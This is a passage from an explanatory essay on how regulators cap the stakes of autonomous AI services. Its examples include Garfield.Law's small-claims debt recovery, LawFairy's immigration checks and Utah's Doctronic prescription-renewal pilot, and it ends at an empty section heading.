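# Stakes caps in the licensing of autonomous AI services

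## What it means to license an AI service below a limit

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a law firm that provides its services through AI. The firm's software helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, as Legal Futures reported in *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. A builder with an unpaid invoice for £90,000 cannot use it.

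A stakes cap is a licence condition that lets an AI system act only on individual cases whose value or severity is below a set limit. It appeals to regulators who want AI systems to do real work before anyone knows how well they do it. Because the cap limits the harm from any one mistake, a regulator can accept a few mistakes.

Garfield is a slightly awkward example because the SRA did not mention a £10,000 condition when it announced the authorisation. The figure is the usual ceiling for small claims in England and Wales, and the firm chose to start there. A self-imposed limit has the same effect on the builder as one set by the regulator, but the effect on the public may differ because the firm can drop its own limit at any time.

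Regulators set three kinds of limit. Legal and financial regulators limit amounts of money, such as the size of a debt or an investment. Medical regulators limit clinical risk, often through a formulary, the list of medicines that a prescribing system may handle. Transport regulators limit an automated vehicle's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it may drive itself.

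All of these are measurable proxies that a regulator limits in place of harm itself, and they track harm only loosely. Losing £9,000 can close a small business, while losing £90,000 may have little effect on a large company. Some work has no obvious quantity to limit. In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second AI-based firm, LawFairy, which analyses visa eligibility and routes to citizenship (Thomas 2026, *Future of law*). A wrong answer there can lead to someone losing the right to live in a country, a harm that can't be measured in pounds.

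### Permission first, liability afterwards

Under a licensing system, a firm needs permission before it acts, must meet conditions while it acts, and can lose the permission. Utah's regulatory sandbox works this way, relaxing a rule for a named firm for a limited time, under supervision and conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it cannot grant this relief unless the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs. Each agreement covers one company, one product and one defined set of tasks. State law requires the agreement to specify the limits on scope, the safeguards, what the firm must disclose to consumers and what it must report. The office may end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the original rule then applies again.

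The SRA authorises a firm, Utah signs an agreement that adjusts a rule, and Australia's financial regulator exempts firms from needing a licence. These legal forms differ, but all three are licences for the purposes of a stakes cap, because the regulator sets conditions in advance and can enforce them by withdrawing permission.

Under liability, a firm acts without prior approval, and those it harms can sue. The prospect of paying damages gives the firm a reason to take care. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the regulator or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm it did, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

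A stakes cap does well on some of these and badly on another. A regulator needs little knowledge of an AI system to apply one. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that emergent behaviour and continued learning make AI failures hard to predict, so rules set in advance are not enough on their own. A regulator can enforce a cap without predicting how a system will fail, because the sum at stake is on the invoice. A cap also makes it less likely that a firm will be unable to pay for the harm it causes. One objection to relying on liability for the most advanced AI, raised in *Certified Safe* (2024), is that some harms would bankrupt the company responsible, but one mishandled £9,000 debt is unlikely to do so.

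A cap probably makes lawsuits less likely, because it keeps losses small and people seldom go to court over small losses. Harms from AI are already hard to trace to particular design choices, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats as one reason to doubt whether existing liability law is adequate. A regulator who relies on a cap therefore has to actively look for errors through reports and audits.

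Regulators use both regulation and liability, as theory recommends. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that regulators know too little to set the right level of safety, that liability is too weak where firms escape suit or cannot pay, and that combining the two is generally better. Utah's agreements preserve patients' right to sue and require companies to insure themselves or carry malpractice cover. The SRA holds named solicitors responsible for everything Garfield's system produces.

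### Four controls that are easy to confuse

A stakes cap usually comes with other controls, and people who discuss these schemes tend to attribute the combined effect to the cap alone. An aggregate cap limits how many cases, users or vehicles, or how much money, a licensee may handle in total, whatever the size of each case. A time limit ends the permission on a set date. Human review requires a person to check the system's decisions, either before they take effect (prospective review) or after (retrospective review).

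The Australian financial sandbox is not specific to AI, but it clearly separates its numerical limits. In *INFO 248 Enhanced regulatory sandbox*, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) limits what each retail client may commit to certain products to A$10,000, total exposure across all clients to A$5 million, and testing to 24 months. A firm whose clients each commit the full A$10,000 reaches the aggregate cap at 500 clients. Without that cap, the firm could sign up any number of people, and one fault in its product might cost thousands of them A$10,000 each. The per-client limit prevents a single retail client from committing the whole A$5 million. A firm that breaches any of the limits loses the sandbox exemption.

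Time limits force the regulator to decide again whether the service should continue, though they do not make it any safer on a given day. Utah allows a first period of up to 12 months and at most two extensions of 12 months each, and its office treats each extension as a new decision.

A numerical cap limits the damage an error can do, while human review reduces the number of errors that get through. Regulators often trade one for the other, citing low stakes as a reason to reduce review. Utah's clinical pilots typically begin with prospective review of every decision, and a system moves to lighter monitoring only after it reaches a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it. Such a test is a stage gate, which a licensee must pass before the regulator relaxes review or raises the limit. Until the system passes, the cap and the reviewer both protect patients, so a good safety record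 from that period can't show how much each contributed.

### How autonomous is autonomous?

Whether a system counts as autonomous is a matter of degree. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a system's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the role that remains for the user, who may be a person or another AI system. A debt-recovery service could sit at any of them:

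| Level | User's role | What the user does | A debt claim at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the system helps on request | The creditor writes the demand letter and asks for suggestions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks; can take over at any time | The creditor and the system each draft parts of the claim |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the system plans and does most of the work | The system prepares the claim and asks the creditor about evidence and tone |
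| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the system gets stuck or wants to do something consequential | The system runs the claim and asks for a signature before filing |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the logs and can only switch the system off | The system pursues the debt from first letter to judgment |

The level of autonomy is a design decision and need not follow from what the system can do. A highly capable system that has to ask before every step has little autonomy. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who all work at ExxonMobil companies, apply the same idea to a company's internal rules in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They first assess an AI agent's capability and treat the result as an upper bound on its autonomy. Risk, reversibility and accountability then decide how much autonomy to allow beneath that bound. They point out that an organisation may also give a less capable system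 more freedom, provided it works within a tight scope. A stakes cap offers roughly the same exchange of a tighter scope for more freedom.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to carry out intentional actions. Agency depends partly on the tools a system has. A system that can use only a calculator, but runs all day with nobody watching, has high autonomy and low agency. In those terms, a stakes cap mostly restricts agency and human review restricts autonomy, so a regulator can tighten or loosen either one separately. Feng and colleagues consider the approver level well suited to work with many low-stakes decisions, because mistakes there do not carry significant risks, but they worry that approvers who lose interest will start approving actions without reviewing them.

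Some of the best-known licensed services are less autonomous than their publicity suggests. The SRA said that Garfield "is not autonomous" and takes a step only with the client's approval. The client is often a small business without a lawyer, so its approval is more a consent to the step than a check on the legal work. In Utah, Doctronic launched an AI system for renewing prescriptions in January 2026, but doctors were still reviewing every refill order in July (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

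If a human approves every output, nobody has tested the system as an autonomous one. The record from such a period is useful for showing how often reviewers agreed with the system, though rubber-stamping would inflate that rate. It cannot show how much harm the system would do alone, because the reviewers stopped some errors before they reached anyone. In a status update on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents but wanted more time before drawing firm conclusions.

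A clinician may still be responsible for an AI system's decisions without reviewing them first. In Utah's pilots, every prescription goes out under a licensed physician's name, including those the physician never sees beforehand. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) raises the objection that this makes the clinician liable for what the AI system does.

### The reasoning behind a cap, and how it could fail

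In its simplest form, the regulator's reasoning is that total harm depends on how often a system errs, how bad each error is and how many cases the system handles, and that a stakes cap limits only how bad each error is.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test a system when a wrong answer would cause worse harm or harm that is harder to undo. A limit in pounds or dollars reflects the severity of an error but is a poor guide to whether anyone can correct it. A firm can refund £5,000, but a patient cannot undo taking a drug, however cheap it was. This is one reason medical regulators limit the kinds of drug and patient an AI service may handle.

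The case for stakes caps rests on three claims, and each could turn out to be false.

The most basic claim for caps is that they contain harm. One severe injury in a case that was properly under the limit would count against this claim, because it would show that the proxy used for the limit had failed to capture the real stakes. So would many small losses, if their total exceeded the harm from the large errors that the cap had prevented. This is a particular danger with software, because the same fault can produce errors in many cases at once (correlated failure), whereas human clerks tend to make different mistakes.

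The number a cap relies on is often easy to adjust, which counts against the claim that caps resist gaming because numbers are easy to check. A creditor might split a £15,000 debt into two claims, or a patient might leave out a symptom that would send the case to a doctor. Bunching, an unusually high number of cases just below the threshold, would also be evidence against the claim if it came from people changing their cases to fit. But some of these changes do no obvious harm, such as when a creditor gives up £500 of a £10,500 debt to qualify.

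Finally, advocates expect caps to produce evidence that could justify more autonomy later. Utah's office says gathering evidence is the main reason for its agreements. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed in *AI Growth Lab* (2025) licensing firms to run pilots under limits and safeguards, and using the results to decide which rule changes to make permanent. Britain has not tried this yet. The version the government announced in *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* helps firms navigate existing rules. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) sets out a similar principle for clinical systems, whose authority would grow only as evidence of their reliability accumulates.

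The expectation fails if a service's record below the limit is a poor guide to how it would perform above it. The cases might be too few to reveal rare errors, or the reviewers might have caught the errors that mattered. Large cases might also be hard in ways that small ones are not. In that case, lowering the limit to contain harm also makes the evidence less useful, because the permitted cases less closely resemble the ones the regulator wants to learn about.

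## Money limits in legal and financial services

Unpaid invoices should be among the easiest cases for a limit in pounds, because the invoice states the sum in dispute from the start. Philip Young, a commercial litigator in London, used to help his brother-in-law, a plumber, chase customers who would not pay. He and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, built Garfield.Law to do the same for people who have no lawyer to help them. A rule-based program follows the court's procedure and keeps overall control, while a large language model helps to write the documents.

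### From reminder letter to trial

A creditor first uploads the unpaid invoice and the contract, if there is one. According to Legal Futures, Garfield then checks whether the claim is too old to bring and looks for signs that the debtor is insolvent. It offers to write a "polite chaser" for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. The creditor checks the facts in the letter before it goes out, and the letter identifies Garfield as an AI service. If the debtor replies with reasons for not paying, Garfield asks the creditor about them and drafts an answer.

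If the debtor still does not pay, Garfield sends a claim form to the county court electronically. Young and Long describe what can happen next in a podcast interview, the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*. If the debtor ignores the claim, Garfield applies for default judgment, which lets the creditor win without a hearing. Debtors who admit the debt usually ask for more time, and Garfield helps the creditor respond. Those who defend the claim must go through telephone mediation and, if that fails, a trial. Garfield prepares the trial documents and a written outline of the argument, but someone else has to speak in court.

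The SRA took eight months to approve Garfield. The regulator required the client's approval and barred the system from proposing case law, the Law Gazette reported. The ban addresses a known problem, because language models sometimes invent court decisions and lawyers have cited them in filings. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database lists more than 1,600 court decisions worldwide that involve AI hallucinations, according to PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court*. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026, the New Law Journal reported. The ban probably limits Garfield little, because small debt claims depend mostly on facts and procedure.

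Young is the solicitor who answers to the SRA for Garfield's work. At launch he read every document the system produced, and he planned to check a sample chosen by risk later. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*, the firm had agreed with the SRA to grow quietly for its first six months, but journalists noticed it and it had to launch in public. Young and Long also described quarterly check-ins with the regulator.

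In April 2026 a lawyer was still checking each document the language model had helped to write. Young told Thomas that the lawyer rarely had to change anything, so the human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". Young did not give a rate, and anyone deciding whether to stop the checks would need to know whether the lawyer changed one document in 50 or one in 5,000.

Garfield's published results measure activity more than accuracy. By June 2026 users had started more than 600 claims, worth about £30 to £10,000 each, and the firm had recovered or resolved more than £500,000 for them, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. That is roughly £800 for each claim started, and even if only half the claims had produced any money, the average recovery would be far below the limit. These figures don't show how many letters or claims contained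 mistakes.

Most of the disputes settled before trial. One that went to trial was a £7,000 claim for unpaid fees by Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, against a hospitality business. The business hired solicitors and counterclaimed. Garfield charged Taquidir about £400 to write her claim, her response to the counterclaim and four witness statements, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*. She decided not to represent herself at trial, so Garfield instructed Dominic Li, a junior barrister she had chosen from a list. The three-hour hearing took place at Wandsworth County Court in May 2026, according to Irish Legal News' *AI law firm wins first court case after landmark trial*. After taking time to consider, the judge awarded Taquidir the full £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim. The Law Gazette dated the award to June.

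This is good evidence that Garfield's paperwork can withstand scrutiny by opposing lawyers and a judge, but weaker evidence about what decided the case. Li said the claim depended on whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were, and the witnesses faced extensive cross-examination, which Li handled for the claimant. The court has not published its judgment, so outsiders can't see how the judge assessed the documents.

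### Where the £10,000 comes from

The £10,000 limit does not appear to be a licence condition. In the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA)'s *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*, Garfield's licence of 14 March 2025 covers five kinds of legal work, including litigation and probate, on general terms that mention neither AI nor a maximum claim. The SRA lists the same five for Vardags, a conventional law firm. As written, the licence would allow Garfield to take on a £10 million lawsuit, though the SRA would presumably raise it at the next check-in.

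The register lists no maximum, but it also omits the ban on case law, so the SRA could have agreed a maximum with the firm in private. However, Young has spoken of moving into fast-track claims, the next tier up in the courts, and has said that people will want human lawyers in the tiers above that. This suggests that the firm chose its own market.

The figure is the court's usual limit for small claims. Under the Ministry of Justice's *PART 27*, which governs such claims, hearings are informal and the winner usually cannot recover legal fees from the loser. The limit was £75 in 1973, according to MoneySavingExpert (2013). The government raised it from £5,000 to £10,000 in 2013 because many claims cost too much to pursue relative to their value. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Solving disputes in the county courts* (2012), ministers had considered £15,000, but most respondents to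 their consultation wanted £10,000 or no increase.

The cap on Garfield's mistakes therefore reflects a judgement ministers made a decade before ChatGPT about how much procedure a dispute deserves. It is not based on any estimate of how often an AI system makes mistakes or what they cost. In 2012 the ministry still aimed to raise the limit to £15,000 later. If a government did that now, Garfield could take on claims 50% larger even if no one had examined its record.

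The small claims limit was designed to keep procedure cheap, so it also confines the AI system to cases with the lightest procedural checks. The usual rules on disclosing documents do not apply to small claims, and under the standard directions each side hands over only the documents it intends to rely on. If Garfield's client leaves out an email that would defeat the claim, the defendant is less likely to find it than in a larger case. The judge may also limit cross-examination. However, a defendant who loses rarely has to pay for the other side's lawyers.

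The court rules do not rely on a single sum. They set different limits for different kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim | Normal limit for the small claims track |
|---|---|
| Most claims, including business debts | £10,000 |
| Personal injury | £10,000 in total, with at most £5,000, £1,500 or £1,000 for the injury itself, depending on the type |
| Repairs that a tenant wants from a landlord | £1,000 for the repairs and £1,000 for any other damages |
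| Harassment or unlawful eviction from a home | Excluded, whatever the value |

Young has named low-value housing disrepair as a possible next area for Garfield. A £1,000 limit on these claims, a tenth of the present limit, would not necessarily reduce the potential harm, because a broken boiler in January can harm a tenant more than an unpaid £9,000 invoice harms a company.

Judges can also consider how complex a case is, not only how much it is worth. The ministry planned in 2012 to let them move complicated cases worth less than £10,000 to the fast track. A fixed cap does not provide this second look. The law reform charity JUSTICE's *Solving disputes in the county courts* (2015) noted that lawmakers created the small claims court for people without lawyers, but that its cases can still become "over complex and long winded". Young describes a typical small claims trial as a one-hour hearing,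 but Taquidir's took three hours.

### What a small judgment can cost the loser

If Garfield mishandles a £2,000 claim, its client will usually lose at most the £2,000 and some fees. A defendant who wrongly loses the same case can lose more. MoneySavingExpert warns that a county court judgment on a credit file can make it harder to get a loan, a phone contract or a tenancy. Missing out on a flat may well be worse than losing £2,000.

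To enforce a judgment, a creditor can ask the court to take money from the debtor's wages, or to secure the debt against the debtor's home and later order a sale. The court can refuse. In 2012 the ministry decided to introduce a minimum debt of £1,000 for such sales, but only for debts under the Consumer Credit Act, which usually don't include ordinary unpaid invoices.

A defendant who owes nothing may still end up paying. If Garfield pursues someone for £600 that they do not owe, a solicitor might charge more than £600 to defend the claim. A defendant who wins normally cannot recover that fee, so paying the £600 may be cheaper. This costs rule leaves defendants without lawyers, as it does small creditors. A defendant who misses the hearing can lose on the claimant's evidence alone. They then have 14 days after receiving notice of the judgment to ask for a new hearing, and must show a good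 reason for their absence and a reasonable prospect of winning.

Garfield's safeguards mostly protect its client. The client approves each step but has little reason to object to a letter that overstates the debt. The defendant depends more on their own readiness to object and on the supervising solicitor, who owes duties to the court. Few errors surface in undefended claims, because a default judgment looks the same whether or not the debt was real.

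Young argues that defendants benefit too, because they receive properly presented claims in an area where many people act for themselves. That is plausible for a defendant whose creditor would have sued anyway, but cheap litigation also leads to claims against people who would not otherwise have been sued. Young said Taquidir's case "would not have existed" without Garfield. The judge found the claim in that case sound, but a cheap service makes unsound claims easier to bring as well. Garfield is also used against individuals. Medical consultants use it to collect fees from patients, often where insurance has not covered the full cost of treatment.

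Money is a better proxy for harm in Australia's sandbox for financial firms. A retail client who puts the maximum of A$10,000 into a new investment service can usually lose no more than that, and chose to take the risk. Because the individual limit is set for retail clients, it also partly accounts for the fact that the same loss hurts some people more than others. Garfield's limit is the same whether the defendant is a restaurant chain or a patient, and its licence doesn't cap the total value of its claims. If all 600 claims had been for the full £10,000, the total in dispute would have been £6 million.

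### Limits that are not in pounds

Artificial Lawyer's *LawFairy 'Technology-Only Law Firm' Gets Regulatory Approval* (2026) reports that LawFairy charges £149 for a one-off immigration eligibility report. That is the only obvious sum in its immigration work, and it doesn't measure the harm a wrong report could do. The Solicitors Regulation Authority said it had authorised LawFairy in the same way as any other law firm.

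LawFairy is limited by the kind of question its software answers. Its founder, Raj Panasar, encoded the immigration rules as fixed decision paths, which lawyers validate. The software applies these paths to the user's answers, so the same facts always give the same result. Generative AI provides only the interface, according to LawFairy (2026). Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* reported that Panasar would rather not call the product AI at all. This makes the comparison with Garfield slightly awkward, but LawFairy's approach to limits is still useful.

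The software covers more than 55 immigration and nationality routes, according to LawFairy's launch statement. It can decide whether a salary meets a visa threshold or whether someone has lived in Britain long enough to settle. When a case calls for judgement, the software organises the evidence and flags the case for a human. Such cases include those that depend on an applicant's credibility, claims for protection, and human rights arguments about whether a refusal would be proportionate. The software also recommends that users who seem vulnerable get advice earlier.

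Limiting the software to cases that are purely a matter of rules probably tracks the risk of error better than a money limit does, but it is harder to apply. Anyone can check whether a debt exceeds £10,000, but deciding whether a case is purely a matter of rules takes some legal judgement, and here the software has to make that decision. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, warned that such a system might not recognise when the facts trigger an exception its rules don't cover. Nick Leale of the law firm CM Murray said in Global Legal Post's *SRA authorises new AI-powered law firm LawFairy* that lawyers often have to apply legal rules to facts that nobody foresaw.

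Panasar says that LawFairy needs no ongoing supervision because immigration lawyers and others have tested it thousands of times. Such tests can show that the software answers correctly in the cases the testers thought of, but Lund worries about the cases they did not anticipate.

Regulators already limit the kinds of work human immigration advisers may do. The Immigration Advice Authority licenses them at three levels, which Legal Choices lists as advice and assistance, casework, and advocacy and representation. LawFairy divides work similarly, checking eligibility and leaving arguments to lawyers.

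House purchases have a price, but a low limit, such as £10,000, would exclude almost all of them. Keith, a British start-up, planned to launch an AI-based conveyancing service in the third quarter of 2026 and to seek authorisation from the Council for Licensed Conveyancers instead of the SRA, according to LawFuel's *AI-Native Law Firm Keith Secures £2M to Automate 80% of Conveyancing Work*. A regulator worried about Keith would have to limit something other than price, such as which stages of a purchase its system could handle alone.

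The American Arbitration Association limited its AI arbitrator by type of case when it launched the service in November 2025. It began with construction disputes that the parties argue on documents alone, and a human arbitrator reviews each award before it is issued. The documents-only condition excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. Taquidir's £7,000 claim would have been a poor candidate because it depended on an oral agreement, while a far larger dispute with clear written records might be easier to decide.

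### Who gets the less tested service

Under a money limit, people with small claims try out the new system while people with large ones keep their human lawyers. This seems unfair, because wealthier clients can let others take the early risks and then adopt the system if it works. An article in the Law Gazette made a similar complaint about the 2012 court reforms, including the higher small claims limit, arguing that several of them disproportionately affected the people least able to get justice.

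The usual reply is that most people with small claims would not have hired a solicitor anyway. Young says that hiring a law firm is usually uneconomic for debts up to around £10,000, so small businesses pursue the debts themselves or give up. He cites survey estimates of uncollected small debts in England that range from £6 billion to more than £23 billion a year, which suggests that nobody has measured them well. Other creditors may ask a general-purpose chatbot, which has no supervising solicitor or professional insurance.

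This reply is strong for Young's brother-in-law, the plumber, but less convincing for some of Garfield's other users. Young said in 2025 that 60% of the law firms using the service were collecting their own debts, and that its other customers ranged from sole traders to "really big companies". Those users could have paid someone to do the work. The reply also does not apply to the defendant, who has to answer the claim without any new help.

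LawFairy raises the same issue with much more at stake. It has worked with the law firm Hogan Lovells and Central England Law Centre on systems to help undocumented children with British nationality law, where legal support is scarce. A child with no lawyer is probably better off with a careful rule-based assessment than with a guess. But if the software wrongly concludes that the child does not qualify, the family may never apply, and then no official or judge would see the mistake, whereas a bad debt claim at least reaches someone with a reason to dispute it.

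"Better than nothing" is also a low standard, and researchers could test whether Garfield meets it by comparing claims brought through Garfield with those of people who represent themselves. They could measure how often the court rejects a claim form, how often a defendant gets a judgment overturned and how much money creditors collect. Without such a comparison, the case that small creditors are better off with Garfield rests mostly on the firm's own figures and one contested trial.

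## Medical risk limits on prescribing and diagnosis

Utah limits which drugs an AI system may handle, for which patients, and what decisions the system may make. It sets no money limit on AI prescribing because even a cheap drug can do lasting harm.

Utah started with smaller projects. According to the National Law Review, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed agreements in 2024 and 2025 with ElizaChat, for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and with Dentacor, for help in diagnosing certain dental conditions. The Doctronic pilot was more ambitious. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce described it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in medical decisions about renewing prescriptions.

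### A renewal from start to finish

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in the title, sets out the refill procedure. Suppose a patient in rural Utah is running out of blood pressure tablets. She opens a free account on Doctronic's website, which must tell her that she is dealing with AI, how the company will use her data and where she can complain to the state. An outside identity service then confirms who she is, which also stops people from opening several accounts to collect several refills.

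Next, she photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks that the name on the label matches hers. If it can't, it stops and gives her an email address for technical support. Otherwise, it searches Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one at a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

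The system then asks what she takes the drug for, whether it is working and whether she has noticed side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in her health and any laboratory tests she was due to have. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, the system also screens for drug interactions and allergies using First Data Bank, a drug database.

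Finally, the system compares all this with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a doctor. It must escalate if the case is complex, the information conflicts or the drug may be causing complications. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point. A renewal goes to the pharmacy she chooses, labelled as AI-generated, and a pharmacist who has doubts can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. In the first phase of the pilot, a doctor must also approve each renewal before the pharmacy receives it.

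Most of these checks rely on what the patient photographs or remembers. A Surescripts record that a patient collected her tablets in March can't show whether her blood pressure has since fallen too low.

### What the agreement allows

Doctronic's system may only renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written, and each renewal covers 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The drug must be on a published formulary, which originally had 192 entries. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

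The rule about existing prescriptions probably limits harm more than any of the others. A clinician has already examined the patient, made a diagnosis and chosen the drug, so the system only has to decide whether anything has changed. However, that can be the hardest thing to judge from an online conversation.

The agreement planned to reduce human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
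|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives a renewal |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the fact |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

In phase two, a doctor may find a mistake only after the patient has begun taking the tablets. In phase three, with a 5% sample, a doctor would review one renewal in 20. The agreement requires Doctronic to measure certain rates before it moves to the next phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but it doesn't set a pass mark for any of them.

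The original plan was also flawed because it counted 250 patients across the whole formulary. That would be little more than one patient per drug if they were spread evenly, and most would probably be renewing a few common drugs. Doctronic could have earned the right to renew blood thinners without prior review based on its record with cholesterol tablets. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can move to phase two, and the office must still approve the move.

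The agreement also protects the doctor whose name goes on each renewal from some licensing action, though patients can still sue. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to take action against the named prescriber solely for relying on the system, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. That promise is hard to reconcile with the office's public FAQ, which describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched".

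Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after its January launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The 12-month agreement took effect when the last party signed it on 24 October 2025, more than two months before patients could use the service. Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year, but the state does not appear to have announced an extension or an end to the pilot. If Doctronic stayed in phase one until October 2026, the system renewed no prescriptions on its own during the first term.

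### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned about the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately pending further discussion (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

The Board's main medical argument was that every refill, though it looks like a clerical task, requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making" so that a clinician can adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without that assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The Board also objected to the process, arguing that people with medical backgrounds must review every proposal before it begins. It accused the state of letting "AI or other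 financial motivations" override its duty to protect patients.

The state replied the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The directors of the division and the AI office noted that 11 of the Board's 14 members had signed the letter, and said that writing it outside a public meeting sidestepped the intent of the state's open meetings law. They also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that neither the state nor the department had any financial interest in the outcome. They refused to suspend the pilot, saying that it was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a doctor was reviewing every refill.

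This is a good answer for phase one, but the Board's argument about reassessment matters most in the later phases, when nobody will check a renewal before the patient receives it. For those phases, the directors pointed to the system's medical interview, its escalation rules and their own power to change or cancel the pilot. They invited the Board to look at the data and future proposals. The AI office and the Board later set up a joint working group.

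The Board and the state disagree partly about what to compare Doctronic with. The Board described how a careful doctor renews a prescription, while the state compared Doctronic with how renewals often happen. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted in its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) that covering clinicians often work through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah's pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation.

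The office admitted that these comparisons have limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Doctronic's system can do neither, and it handles long-term conditions, for which the office said a full medical history is most useful. Both sides could be right, in that many human renewals may fall short of the Board's standard and an AI system could still do worse.

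In the memorandum, the office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record from another provider or arrange a free video appointment. It decided against this because some patients have no regular doctor; by one estimate, about 22% of Utah adults don't have one. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book an appointment, and note the reason if they declined. This keeps the service open to the people who most need it, although the system has the least information about them.

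### How well a drug list limits harm

A formulary limits the harm from prescribing mistakes by excluding the drugs for which a mistake would be most serious. Doctronic's includes vitamins, antacids and hay fever tablets, which are unlikely to do much harm. But it also includes apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. The original list contained flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can itself cause dangerous ones. It also included a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate, although Doctronic had promised in its proposal to focus on drugs with low potential for abuse.

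Clinicians licensed in Utah reviewed the list before launch and had some riskier drugs taken off, but flecainide came off only after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns about drugs on the list. The office recommended removing flecainide in its May memorandum and has since removed butalbital as well. The quality of a drug list therefore depends on who reviews it, and the boards would have been an obvious group to ask before launch.

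Flecainide also shows why a drug's name is an imperfect proxy for risk. A patient may take it safely for years, have a heart attack, and then be in danger from the same dose. A fixed list of drugs can't account for that, so the system has to ask whether the patient has had a heart attack. Researchers cited in Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* raised a similar concern about drugs that need frequent dose changes and patients whose condition can change quickly.

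The state's account of the formulary is inconsistent. In its memorandum, the state says that the formulary excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, and argues that compulsory access to health records would therefore add little. But it also proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory results on file before renewing a blood thinner, and elsewhere mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the formulary. The formulary does leave out some of the most closely monitored drugs, but the state overstated how far this removes the need for laboratory results.

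For several of the riskier drugs that stayed on the list, the office proposed extra conditions:

| Drug | Proposed conditions |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Questions about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures before every refill, with any "yes" going to a doctor; a first supply of only 30 days; a doctor's visit at about day 90 and reviews twice a year after that |
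| Prednisone, a steroid | No automatic renewal of short tapering courses; for long-term use, a doctor's visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A basic blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill; a doctor's visit at day 90 |

Like LawFairy's limits, these conditions probably fit the risk better than a simple cut-off, but they are harder to enforce because someone has to read the conversation to check that the system asked about bleeding and understood the reply.

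The state could have removed the blood thinners altogether, but patients can also be harmed when they run out of medicine. Someone who takes apixaban for an irregular heartbeat has a higher risk of stroke without it. The office cited an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to people not taking medication as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, including being unable to afford the drug.

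### What the first five months showed

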